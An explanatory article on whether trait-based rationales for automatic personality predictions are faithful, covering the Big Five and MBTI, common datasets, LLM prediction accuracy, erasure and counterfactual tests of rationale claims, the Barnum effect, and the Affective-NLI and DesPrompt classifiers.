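# Testing whether trait-based explanations of personality predictions are faithful

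## Personality prediction from text, and what it means to explain it

Automatic personality prediction estimates a person's psychological traits from what they have written or said. A trait, such as conscientiousness, is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in certain ways. A typical system takes a text and returns a label such as "high conscientiousness", often with a probability. Some systems add a rationale, a written reason that links passages of the text to a trait description. A trait description is a plain statement of what people high or low on the trait are like. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, warn of misuse in hiring, healthcare and justice. Someone who receives a rationale in such a setting will tend to assume that it describes how the system made the prediction, but it may not.

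Take five sentences by an invented nurse:

> I have been a nurse on a surgical ward for eleven years. Before every handover I check the drug chart twice. My husband laughs at the lists I keep on the fridge. Last week I forgot my sister's birthday again. On my days off I like to sit in the garden and do nothing.

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, rates this text "high conscientiousness" with probability 0.82. The rationale describes the writer as "organized, responsible, diligent" and cites the drug chart and the lists. Most readers would accept this rationale, but they can't tell from the text alone whether the drug chart and the lists contributed to the 0.82.

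### The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types

Most personality research describes people on five scales, known as the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organization, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). The scales grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which holds that languages develop ordinary adjectives for the differences between people that matter most in social life. Researchers therefore gave people long lists of adjectives, asked which ones described them, and looked for groups of words that people tended to choose together. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) recounts that five groups kept appearing.

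Each of the five traits is broad, so psychologists divide it into facets. The NEO inventory, a widely used questionnaire, has six per trait. Those of conscientiousness are competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline and deliberation. Two people with the same trait score can have quite different facet scores. Gjurković describes one person who is average on every facet of extraversion and another whose average comes from very high excitement-seeking and very low cheerfulness. In the nurse's text, the double check of the drug chart relates to deliberation and the lists to order, while the forgotten birthday counts, if anything, against dutifulness. A rationale that mentions only "conscientiousness" leaves out these distinctions between facets.

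The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Businesses use it for training, and large online communities have formed around the types. Psychologists have been much more critical. Studies have found it less reliable and less valid than other instruments, and the central objection is that its either-or choices separate many people who hardly differ, since most people score near the middle of any personality scale. The MBTI does overlap with the Big Five (judging versus perceiving correlates with conscientiousness, for example), but it has no counterpart to neuroticism. Computer scientists still use it largely because people post their types online, which gives researchers large amounts of labeled data.

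### From questionnaire answers to labels

Nearly every Big Five label comes from a questionnaire. The person rates their agreement with each item, a single statement such as "does a thorough job", usually from 1 to 5. The short BFI-10 has ten items, two per trait. The IPIP-50, a free questionnaire that *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes, has ten per trait, and the long NEO has 240 items.

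The BFI-10 scores conscientiousness by averaging two items, "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". Agreeing with the first indicates low conscientiousness, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. If the nurse answers 2 to "lazy" and 5 to "thorough", her score is (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5. The score has the weaknesses of self-report. People shade their answers toward what looks good, and they hold themselves to different standards. One person may feel sociable after a single party a month, while another may feel sociable only with company every day.

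Many classifiers need two categories, so researchers divide trait scores into "high" and "low", often at the sample median (a median split). Di Cursi and colleagues used a different threshold for a set of Reddit users whose scores ran from 1 to 100. They rescaled the scores to the 1–5 range of a Facebook collection and set the threshold at the highest score labelled "low" in that collection, so only strong cases counted as "high". For conscientiousness, this left 2,512 "high" texts and 11,709 "low" ones, compared with 1,253 and 1,214 in a well-known collection of essays. A person slightly above average could therefore be labelled "high" in one collection and "low" in another.

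The cut also affects how to interpret accuracy. On the Reddit texts, a program that always answered "low" would be right 82 per cent of the time on conscientiousness without using the text at all.

### The text collections

Five collections recur in this research.

| Collection | Texts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays by students | Big Five questionnaire, reduced to high/low |
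| PANDORA | 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 users | Test results that users posted themselves; Big Five scores for 1,608 users |
| Kaggle MBTI posts | About 430,000 posts by 8,600 members of the Personality Cafe forum | MBTI type given by the member |
| myPersonality | Facebook status updates by about 75,000 users; closed to researchers since 2018, with a public sample of about 250 users | Big Five questionnaire |
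| FriendsPersona | Short scenes of dialogue from the television comedy *Friends* | Annotators' judgements of the characters' Big Five traits |

The labels record different things. Gjurković distinguishes recognizing self-reported personality from predicting how a person seems to others, and FriendsPersona belongs to the second category. A model trained on it learns to predict how annotators judged scripted characters. The forum labels are even weaker measurements, because many people who declare an MBTI type have never taken the official test.

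The personality labels in PANDORA come from about a dozen online tests, whose results users had copied into their comments as raw scores, percentiles or words such as "average". Gjurković extracted about 80 per cent of a first batch correctly by program, did the rest by hand, and converted everything to a common scale. PANDORA also includes age, gender and location for many users. In his experiments, a model could predict a writer's gender with over 90 per cent accuracy and age with correlations of up to 0.7, while correlations for the Big Five were between 0.2 and 0.4. Demographics are much easier to predict from writing than traits are, and a classifier will learn the stronger demographic patterns first.

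### How well prediction works

In 2025 a team at Kent State University built a benchmark from real conversations. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, paired the interview transcripts of 518 adults with their BFI-10 scores. Each person had talked for about 15 minutes in answer to set questions about daily activities, a difficult experience, and good and bad events. The team tried three approaches:

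- They prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial large language model (LLM), for a score between 1 and 5 on each trait.
- They fine-tuned two open models, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they trained them further on the interviews.
- They fitted a regression to embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning.

The team tested GPT-4.1 Mini with two prompts. With one, the model gave scores directly. With the other, a chain-of-thought prompt, it first had to summarize the interview, pick out statements linked to each trait and justify its scores. The team measured success by the correlation between predicted and self-reported scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

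When GPT-4.1 Mini gave scores directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.13 for agreeableness, and below 0.07 for the other three traits. Having the model write out reasons first made little difference. The correlation fell to 0.24 for conscientiousness, barely changed for agreeableness, rose from 0.02 to 0.05 for openness, and fell to about zero for neuroticism and extraversion.

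A fine-tuned encoder model achieved the best result, 0.255 for openness. Fine-tuned Llama reached at most 0.164, and the embeddings stayed below 0.12.

A correlation of 0.25 means that the predictions account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the scores. If predicted and actual scores follow a joint normal distribution, and a median split labels each "high" or "low", the two labels agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.25 that is 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

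Most published classifiers perform at a similar level. Di Cursi and colleagues report that accuracy on Essays was usually 0.55 to 0.65 before LLMs, which by the same formula corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.16 to 0.45. They tested five LLMs on three collections and found no general improvement. Of their 135 experiments, 13 met the lenient criterion of an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of at least 0.5 on both "high" and "low".

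Newer and larger models also predicted personality poorly from the interviews. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-Mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a DeepSeek model, and found no correlation above 0.27. They also ran GPT-4.1-Mini three times on 50 of the interviews with the segments in a different order. The trait scores hardly changed, which shows that a model's scores can be consistent without being accurate.

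Other studies have had more success. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial LLMs to score personality from recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. The researchers asked the models to answer personality questions as each speaker would (University of Michigan, *Say what's on your mind*). The resulting scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, another person's ratings usually do, and the average over all the models did best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

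The materials probably explain part of the gap. Two items per trait give a noisy score, which limits how highly any prediction can correlate with it. The Kent State interviews came from studies of people under strain or in transition, and the team had stripped punctuation and common words from the transcripts, which may have removed usable signal. How researchers obtain the text also matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 conducted the personality interview and correlations reached 0.443. Customization helps too, since general-purpose LLMs without further training agreed least with self-reports in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. Ordinary social-media posts seem to be poor material. In *Large Language Models as Digital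 Twins* (2026), LLMs filled in a 60-item questionnaire on behalf of particular users, and access to the users' posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate.

So the signal is usually weak, sometimes moderate, and hard to predict for a new system. Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs can serve as auxiliary tools but cannot yet replace validated tests when the stakes are high.

A model's rationales do not become less plausible as its predictions become less accurate. In the interview benchmark, the chain-of-thought prompt required a justification for every score, but the extraversion scores correlated with the true scores at only 0.005. In the follow-up, one participant described a week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and the model rated their extraversion 4.5 out of 5. The week was a plausible reason for a high score, but the participant's own score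 was 2.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the error came from treating a passing state as a lasting trait.

The probability attached to a prediction may also be unreliable. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites a study in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence matched its accuracy poorly. Unless someone has checked the nurse's classifier on people with known scores, we can't assume that 82 out of 100 people given a probability of 0.82 are highly conscientious.

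### Three things called interpretable

Developers call several different kinds of system "interpretable". The simplest is a model whose steps a person can read. Suppose the nurse's classifier has a list of words worth set numbers of points, adds up the points for "check" and "lists", and converts the sum into a probability by a fixed formula, so that anyone can redo the calculation. Some personality systems aim for something similar by scoring questionnaire items first and computing the trait from those scores. But *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists that a claim to readability needs checking like any other. Its example is attention, the weights by which a neural network draws on some words more than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that use.

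Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and applies an analysis tool afterwards. The tool might produce a heat map that gives each word of the nurse's text a number for its estimated contribution to the 0.82. These estimates can be wrong. A separate text generator can also explain the prediction. If developers train it on explanations that people wrote, it will produce similar ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the classifier works.

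Finally, an LLM can both make the prediction and explain it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes several forms of self-explanation: a series of steps before the answer, a list of important words, or a statement of what would have changed the answer. In the nurse's case, the LLM might write that its rating would have been lower without the drug chart. This is a claim about the model's behaviour that can be true or false, and the LLM may not have the information to get it right. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that LLMs learn from human writing and then from human preferences, both of which favour explanations that sound right, whether or not they are accurate.

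### Faithful, plausible, valid

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Because there is no agreed account of what a model's reasoning process is, a narrower definition is easier to use: a faithful explanation is accurate about what drove the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Valid*, a term from psychological testing, applies to the prediction, which is valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Accuracy is only part of the evidence for validity. Gjurković imagines a data set in which all the users high in openness are men. A model could score well on it by detecting talk of sports and cars, but it would be measuring gender, not openness.

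The nurse's text shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose her questionnaire score is 2.0, so "high conscientiousness" is wrong, and the classifier is the one that adds up points for words. The explanation that "check" and "lists" raised the score is faithful, because those words did add points to the sum. That makes it useful to the developer, who can see where the model went wrong.

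Now suppose her score is 4.5 and the classifier is a neural network that has learned from its training data that hospital staff tend to score high. It responds to "nurse" and "ward", but the rationale cites the drug chart and the lists. The prediction is right and the rationale is convincing, but the rationale is unfaithful, because the probability would stay near 0.82 if both cited sentences were deleted. The prediction is not valid either, since a careless nurse would get the same rating. A faithful explanation would be that the text mentions a hospital ward, which is a poor reason to call anyone conscientious.

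So human approval cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people to judge an explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with human-provided correct answers, because this introduces ideas about what the model should have done. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although none of the highlights reflects how the model works. The worst outcome may be when someone with power over others, such as a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending, is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

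Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg call for judging faithfulness by degree, with room to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. Researchers had mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and refuted it by counterexample. For instance, a common assumption is that a model reasons alike when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so two nearly identical texts with the same prediction and different explanations are enough to call a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think almost any method will fail such a test somewhere, because an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and has to leave something out. The degree of faithfulness may vary between models, tasks, and kinds of input for the same model. A system might give accurate reasons for texts about household routines and misleading ones whenever the writer mentions a job. For the nurse, we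 would want to know how much of the 0.82 depends on the drug chart and the lists, and whether the answer is similar for other people who write about their work.

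## Turning an explanation into claims that can be tested

A rationale makes several claims about the model, and some can be true while others are false. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter most, and they recommend checking those claims with stress tests. When the rationale is in words, someone first has to work out what it claims.

### Four claims in the nurse's rationale

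Suppose the full rationale for the nurse's 0.82 reads:

> The writer checks the drug chart twice before every handover and keeps lists at home. This fits someone organized, responsible, diligent.

The rationale leaves out her job, although her text opens with it. Anyone who uses the rationale to explain the 0.82 accepts four claims.

| Claim | Meaning in the nurse's case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
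| Influence | The drug chart and the lists affected the probability | The probability stays about the same without them |
| Direction | They raised it | The probability goes up without them |
| Trait link | They raised it because they show an organized, responsible, diligent person | Equally diligent behaviour in other words has no effect, or careless behaviour in similar words has the same effect |
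| Completeness | Nothing else in the text mattered much | A change to something the rationale omits, such as her job, moves the probability a lot |

The usual check on influence is an erasure test, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. An auditor should remove the cited passages both one at a time and together. If one sign of carefulness is enough for the classifier to reach 0.82, deleting only the drug chart will not change the output while the lists remain. The auditor also needs a threshold for calling two outputs "about the same". If replacing "garden" with "yard" changes the probability by 0.02, a drop of 0.02 after deleting the drug chart is no evidence of influence. The change produced by irrelevant edits like this one is called the noise floor.

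An explanation can be right that a passage influenced the prediction but wrong about the direction. For example, the people in the training data who wrote about checking things twice may have been mostly anxious and scored a little lower on conscientiousness. The classifier might then return a higher score, 0.88, without the drug chart passage, which would mean the passage counted against the prediction it is supposed to support.

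The trait link is harder to define, because it has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the words "organized, responsible, diligent" were used in the calculation. If a separate program adds the description after the classifier has finished, the system's design shows that this reading is false, and no experiment is needed. On the weak reading, the classifier responds to the kind of behaviour that the words describe, whether or not it receives the words. Such a classifier should still respond if the text is changed so that the nurse checks her bicycle brakes before every ride instead of checking the drug chart. It should respond very differently to "I never check the drug chart before a handover". If the probability stays at 0.82 after that change, the classifier is probably responding to hospital vocabulary.

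A reader who is given two reasons for a prediction will assume that there was no bigger one, so it is fair to test the claim that the rationale is complete, even if that claim is only implied. A counterfactual test changes one feature, such as the person's job, and keeps the rest the same. Since every explanation leaves something out, the auditor has to decide beforehand how much influence an omitted feature may have. One reasonable limit is that it should not matter more than the cited passages. A single omitted feature over the limit refutes the claim, but no number of tests can prove it, because there is always another feature to change.

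Suppose removing the two cited passages lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.74, while changing the nurse on a surgical ward to a clerk in a shoe shop lowers it to 0.51. The claims about influence and direction hold, but the claim of completeness fails, because the rationale gives a real but minor reason and omits the main one, the person's job. A developer told only that the rationale was "unfaithful" would not know what to fix.

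Published explanations can mix tested and untested claims. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) describes ROME, a system that predicts MBTI types by way of questionnaire items. In a case study of one user, the researchers tested the items' influence by removing them one at a time to find which affected the prediction most. GPT-4o then picked out passages from the user's posts that matched the most influential items in meaning, but this did not test whether the passages themselves had influenced ROME.

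### Why a reader's approval tests none of them

Refuting any of the four claims by experiment requires seeing the classifier's output on a changed text. A reader who approves the rationale has seen only the original text, the score of 0.82 and the rationale. All three would look the same if the classifier responded only to "nurse" and "ward", in which case all four claims would be false.

More text from the model does not necessarily help. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps of a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, worked through simple arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended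 on the deleted one. They then showed people four earlier sentences and asked them to pick the only one whose deletion had changed the later sentence's meaning.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time. In one problem about a runner, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered to this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an earlier sentence that had already given the distance made no difference, although it seems the likelier source.

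These people judged steps in arithmetic, so the 29 per cent may not carry over to personality ratings. But readers of the nurse's rationale could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the drug chart caused the rating, because the chart is related in meaning to diligence.

### PersonalityEvd: scoring rationales against human ones

Knowledgeable readers can judge whether a rationale picks out the right behaviour. In *Revealing Personality Traits*, Sun, Zhao and Jin (2024) built a benchmark for this, PersonalityEvd, from dialogues in Chinese television series. They start from the theory that a trait is a stable pattern of momentary states. A state is how someone thinks, feels and behaves in one situation, so even an organized person can sometimes be careless. Each explanation goes from particular utterances to the speaker's state in one dialogue, and then from the states in many dialogues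 to the trait.

If the nurse were a character in one of these series, the annotation of one scene would cite her line about the drug chart and summarize it. It would then link the summary to a characteristic from the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and label her state "high", "low" or "uncertain". After about 27 scenes, a second annotation would collect the evidence for each facet of conscientiousness and label the trait.

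GPT-4 Turbo drafted the state annotations. Twelve psychology undergraduates corrected the drafts and redid about 30 per cent of them, and two graduate students reviewed everything. Six more undergraduates annotated the traits. Three worked on each speaker, first separately and then together until they agreed. The finished collection covers 72 speakers and 1,924 dialogues. It excludes dialogues with no evidence on any trait or with contradictory evidence, so the evidence is clearer and more consistent than in ordinary conversation.

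A model tested on PersonalityEvd has to produce a label and a rationale that cites evidence. The team used F1 to score how well the citations overlapped with the reference annotations. They scored the wording with an automatic similarity measure and had two LLMs rate the overlap in meaning. On states, two small fine-tuned models, ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen1.5-7B, reached a citation F1 of about 0.75, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.71 without fine-tuning. On traits, where the models had to cite whole dialogues, the two small models reached only 0.40 and 0.44. For states, the annotators had cited about half of the speaker's lines, so even careless citation would produce some overlap, which makes those scores less impressive.

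Psychology undergraduates also rated 50 trait rationales from 1 to 5, with five raters for each. Sun and colleagues define "plausibility" as comprehensive and correct trait evidence, which is a stricter standard than being convincing. The reference rationales averaged 4.31 for plausibility, while those of the two fine-tuned models averaged 2.59 and 2.65. The models' rationales scored much higher on fluency, at 3.82 and 3.90, so the raters did not judge plausibility by fluency alone.

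These scores measure agreement with careful readers about which behaviour bears on a trait. They are useful to someone who uses rationales to find passages to reread, and they rightly penalise a system that cites a remark about the weather as evidence of diligence. But the scoring doesn't test any of the four claims. The reference rationales record the annotators' conclusions, and they would earn the same 4.31 if attached to the output of a classifier that responds only to job titles, while a truthful report that the classifier had responded to "ward" would score badly.

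A model can give good citations and still predict poorly. GPT-4 Turbo's citations were nearly as good overall as those of the fine-tuned models, but it labelled only 50 per cent of conscientiousness states correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the fine-tuned models.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether evidence improves prediction. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B to give only a label, to write the evidence and then the label, or to do both tasks.

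| Training | Output when tested | Accuracy on states (%) | Accuracy on traits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Label only | 64.84 | 75.83 |
| Evidence, then label | Evidence, then label | 64.62 | 77.78 |
| Both tasks | Label only | 66.94 | 75.53 |
| Both tasks | Evidence, then label | 66.55 | 75.55 |

Writing the evidence first made almost no difference on states. On traits it added about two percentage points, which is only about seven of the 360 labels (72 speakers with five traits each). The best result on states came from the model that had trained on both tasks and gave only the label when tested, so evidence seems to be useful for training. But this result can't show that a written rationale leads to the label, because the model wrote none when tested. The nearly equal scores of 64.62 and 64.84 also don't show that the rationales had no effect, because a model could rely on its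 rationales and still be right equally often.

In a further experiment, the team gave the model descriptions of each speaker's states instead of the dialogues. Accuracy on traits rose from 77.78 to 83.52 per cent with the reference descriptions, but only to 77.99 per cent with descriptions the model had produced itself. The reference descriptions helped more partly because the annotators had used them to choose the trait labels.

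### The Barnum effect

The nurse may not be a better judge than an outside reader, even though she knows whether she is organized. People readily accept vague personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone as accurate accounts of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, showed that students in his psychology class would accept a generic personality sketch as a description of themselves. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a typed sketch with each student's name on it. The sketches were identical and contained 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13. On a scale from 0 to 5, all but one gave the test at least a 4, and all but five gave the sketch at least a 4.

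Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet rated the test at 4. Once the sketch seemed accurate enough, students also approved of the method behind it. The nurse could likewise find that an explanation sounds right and conclude that the classifier works as described.

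Forer's explanation was that nearly everyone shows every trait to some degree, so people differ mainly in how strongly they show each one. A statement that is true of nearly everyone doesn't distinguish people, so agreement with it is useless as evidence. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a literature review, lists flattering content and wording open to interpretation as other possible reasons people accept such statements. "Organized, responsible, diligent" is both broad and flattering. The nurse would probably agree with it, and so would many people whom the classifier rates low.

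The Barnum effect is strong even among psychology students. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 undergraduates took a fake online test before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85 per cent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 per cent were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

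People also tend to rate a vague personality report as accurate when they think an algorithm produced it. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, gave 441 people a fake personality test and then the same vague report, which was presented as an algorithm's work. The participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. They then looked at photographs of invented politicians. Those who saw some candidates marked as more than 90 per cent compatible with them were more willing to vote for those candidates. Everyone had received the report, so the experiment does not show how much the report added to the algorithm's influence.

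People are also more likely to approve of a prediction when it is favourable. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and a personality test. For the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, a favourable AI prediction had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 lower, and the personality test scored about the same. Unfavourable predictions lowered the ratings by 1.19 points. A companion study, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), also found that people considered favourable AI predictions more personalized, reliable and useful. If this holds for trait ratings, people rated "high conscientiousness" will tend to approve their rationales and people rated "low" will tend to dispute them, even if the rationales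 are equally faithful.

A rationale that makes sense to people is weak evidence of how a system works, because people may supply the reasons themselves. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022) convinced 59 people that a sham machine could read their attitudes from their brains. The machine gave them random feedback about their attitude to charity, and about 80 per cent offered rationalizations for it.

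Those experiments used fake assessments. High accuracy ratings are harder to interpret when the assessment is real. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people had 20 short conversations with an LLM, and a second LLM scored their traits from the transcripts. The participants also completed the IPIP-50 questionnaire and rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference between the ratings on any trait. Yet the two sets of trait scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58 and differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. No one rated another person's profile, so we can't tell how much of the 4 out of 5 was due to the Barnum effect.

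The study closest to the nurse's case concerns values, such as tradition or independence, instead of traits. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values, with evidence from their messages. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The AI's predictions matched participants' questionnaire answers only moderately, and tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants objected when the AI read too much into what they happened to say or missed cultural nuances. They could judge whether a conclusion fitted them, but not whether the AI would have reached the same conclusion without the messages it cited.

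## Giving the classifier a description of each trait

On the strong reading of the nurse's rationale, the classifier used the words "organized, responsible, diligent" to calculate the 0.82. Many classifiers can't do this because they never receive a description of the trait. The developer codes high conscientiousness as class 1 and low as class 0, and training adjusts the network until texts by people in class 1 tend to produce a 1. Training would run the same way if class 1 meant owning a dog. The network can learn only what distinguishes the two sets of texts. *LLM vs Small Model?* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier personality systems for ignoring what the labels mean.

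Adding a description changes the task, because the classifier now receives both the text and a statement about the person and has to judge whether the statement fits.

### Classification as inference

The standard version of this task is natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). "Before every handover I check the drug chart twice" entails "I look at the drug chart", contradicts "I never look at the drug chart", and is neutral about "I am married". Models learn the task from large collections of sentence pairs with known answers.

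*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed treating text classification as NLI. The text is the premise, and the label, written out as a sentence, is the hypothesis. A model that has learned NLI can then apply a label it has seen no examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) applied this to the Big Five, using keywords for the two extremes of each trait as labels.

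Traits fit this scheme less well than topics do. A text about football is clearly about sport, but no single habit is enough to establish whether someone is an organized person, so a strict reader of the nurse's text might answer "neutral". Developers can address this by training the model further on texts with personality labels. But the model may then again learn whatever separates the two sets of texts, without relying on the description.

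### Affective-NLI step by step

Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Affective-NLI*, built a system of this kind for conversations. It judges one speaker on one trait at a time:

1. A separate model labels each utterance with one of six emotions or "neutral". A template turns the label into a short remark after the utterance, for example that the speaker responds with sadness. In a check on 1,000 utterances, these labels were right 79 per cent of the time for FriendsPersona and 82 per cent for a Chinese collection, CPED.
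2. The system adds a description of the trait. Each trait has a positive and a negative one. For conscientiousness, the positive description begins "organized, responsible, diligent, detail-oriented" and goes on to goals, duty and self-discipline. The negative one begins "disorganized, careless, impulsive, lacking discipline".
3. The prompt ends with the question "Is it correct?" and a blank, which a language model fills with "yes" or "no". The model does this once for each description.
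4. The system combines the four resulting probabilities into a decision.

In training, the right answers for a speaker labelled "high" are "yes" to the positive description and "no" to the negative one. For a speaker labelled "low" they are the reverse. The system then predicts "high" if

P_pos(yes) + P_neg(no) > P_pos(no) + P_neg(yes),

where "pos" and "neg" stand for the two descriptions.

Suppose the nurse's five sentences came from a conversation. For the positive description, the model assigns a probability of 0.76 to "yes" and 0.24 to "no". For the negative description, it assigns 0.12 to "yes" and 0.88 to "no". The left side is 0.76 + 0.88 = 1.64 and the right side is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, so the prediction is "high". Half of the left side, 0.82, could serve as the reported probability.

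If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, the rule reduces to P_pos(yes) > P_neg(yes), so the result depends only on which description gets the higher probability of "yes". For a text about the weather, the model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.10 for the positive description and 0.04 for the negative one. Neither description fits, but the system outputs "high", with a combined score of 0.53. For another text, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.84, which gives the same output and score even though "yes" is likely for two opposite descriptions of the same person. Ordinary NLI could label the first text "neutral", but Affective-NLI allows only "yes" and "no". An auditor should therefore ask for the separate probabilities.

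### How much the descriptions helped

Wen and colleagues tested three versions, built on the language models RoBERTa, T5 and Llama. The baselines were RoBERTa fine-tuned on labels alone and a fill-in-the-blank system from *DesPrompt* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2023). The team translated CPED, which has about 12,000 dialogues from 40 Chinese television shows, into English. The first row of the table is calculated from the share of "high" and "low" labels in each whole collection.

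| System | Accuracy on FriendsPersona | Accuracy on CPED |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 0.570 | 0.598 |
| RoBERTa with bare labels (best of three versions) | 0.573 | 0.610 |
| DesPrompt | 0.550 | 0.613 |
| Affective-NLI with RoBERTa | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Affective-NLI with Llama | 0.597 | 0.627 |
| Affective-NLI with T5 | 0.613 | 0.648 |

Wen and colleagues report a 6 to 7 per cent improvement over the best baseline, which is 4.0 percentage points on FriendsPersona and 3.5 on CPED. Part of this may be due to T5, which no baseline used. When the method and the baseline both use RoBERTa, the gain is 2.4 points on FriendsPersona and 1.4 on CPED, and the emotion tags account for some of that. On conscientiousness in CPED, the T5 version scored 0.656, while always answering "high" would score about 0.67. The FriendsPersona test set had only about 71 dialogues, so a difference of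 four points on a single trait is about three dialogues.

The team also tested the T5 version with parts removed or replaced. Using the name of the trait instead of its descriptions lowered accuracy on both collections, by an amount the team calls significant. Wen and colleagues had expected names to work less well, because words such as "conscientiousness" are rare in everyday language and a model may have learned little about them. Accuracy also fell without the emotion tags and without the negative descriptions.

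In this experiment, training with descriptions produced a better classifier than training with names, but the finished classifier may still not respond to what the descriptions mean. The training data contained only ten descriptions, two for each trait, and each always came with the same pattern of right answers. A network can succeed under those conditions by using "organized, responsible, diligent" as a long code for class 1. It would then work like a bare-label classifier, and the trait link would fail on the strong reading in practice, even though the words are part of the input. A more direct test is to swap the descriptions after training and check whether the answers change to match.

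### DesPrompt: choosing adjectives

DesPrompt adds a short sentence with a gap, such as "I'm ___", after the text, and a language model assigns a probability to each adjective that could fill the gap. The starting list has 435 adjectives from a psychological study in which students rated themselves and people they knew. Each adjective has a score from −1 to 1 for its relation to each trait. DesPrompt adds synonyms and antonyms, which brings the list for conscientiousness to 1,530 words. It then weights each word by its relation to the trait and by how readily the language model produces it, and drops words with low weights. The score for "high" is the sum of each "high" word's probability times its weight.

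A user can therefore see how much each adjective contributed to the score. Suppose that after the nurse's text "organized" has probability 0.03 and weight 0.004, while "on time" has probability 0.05 and weight 0.003. Their contributions are the products, 0.00012 and 0.00015, so "on time" mattered slightly more. This explanation is faithful to the last step of the calculation, but it doesn't show which of her sentences made either term likely.

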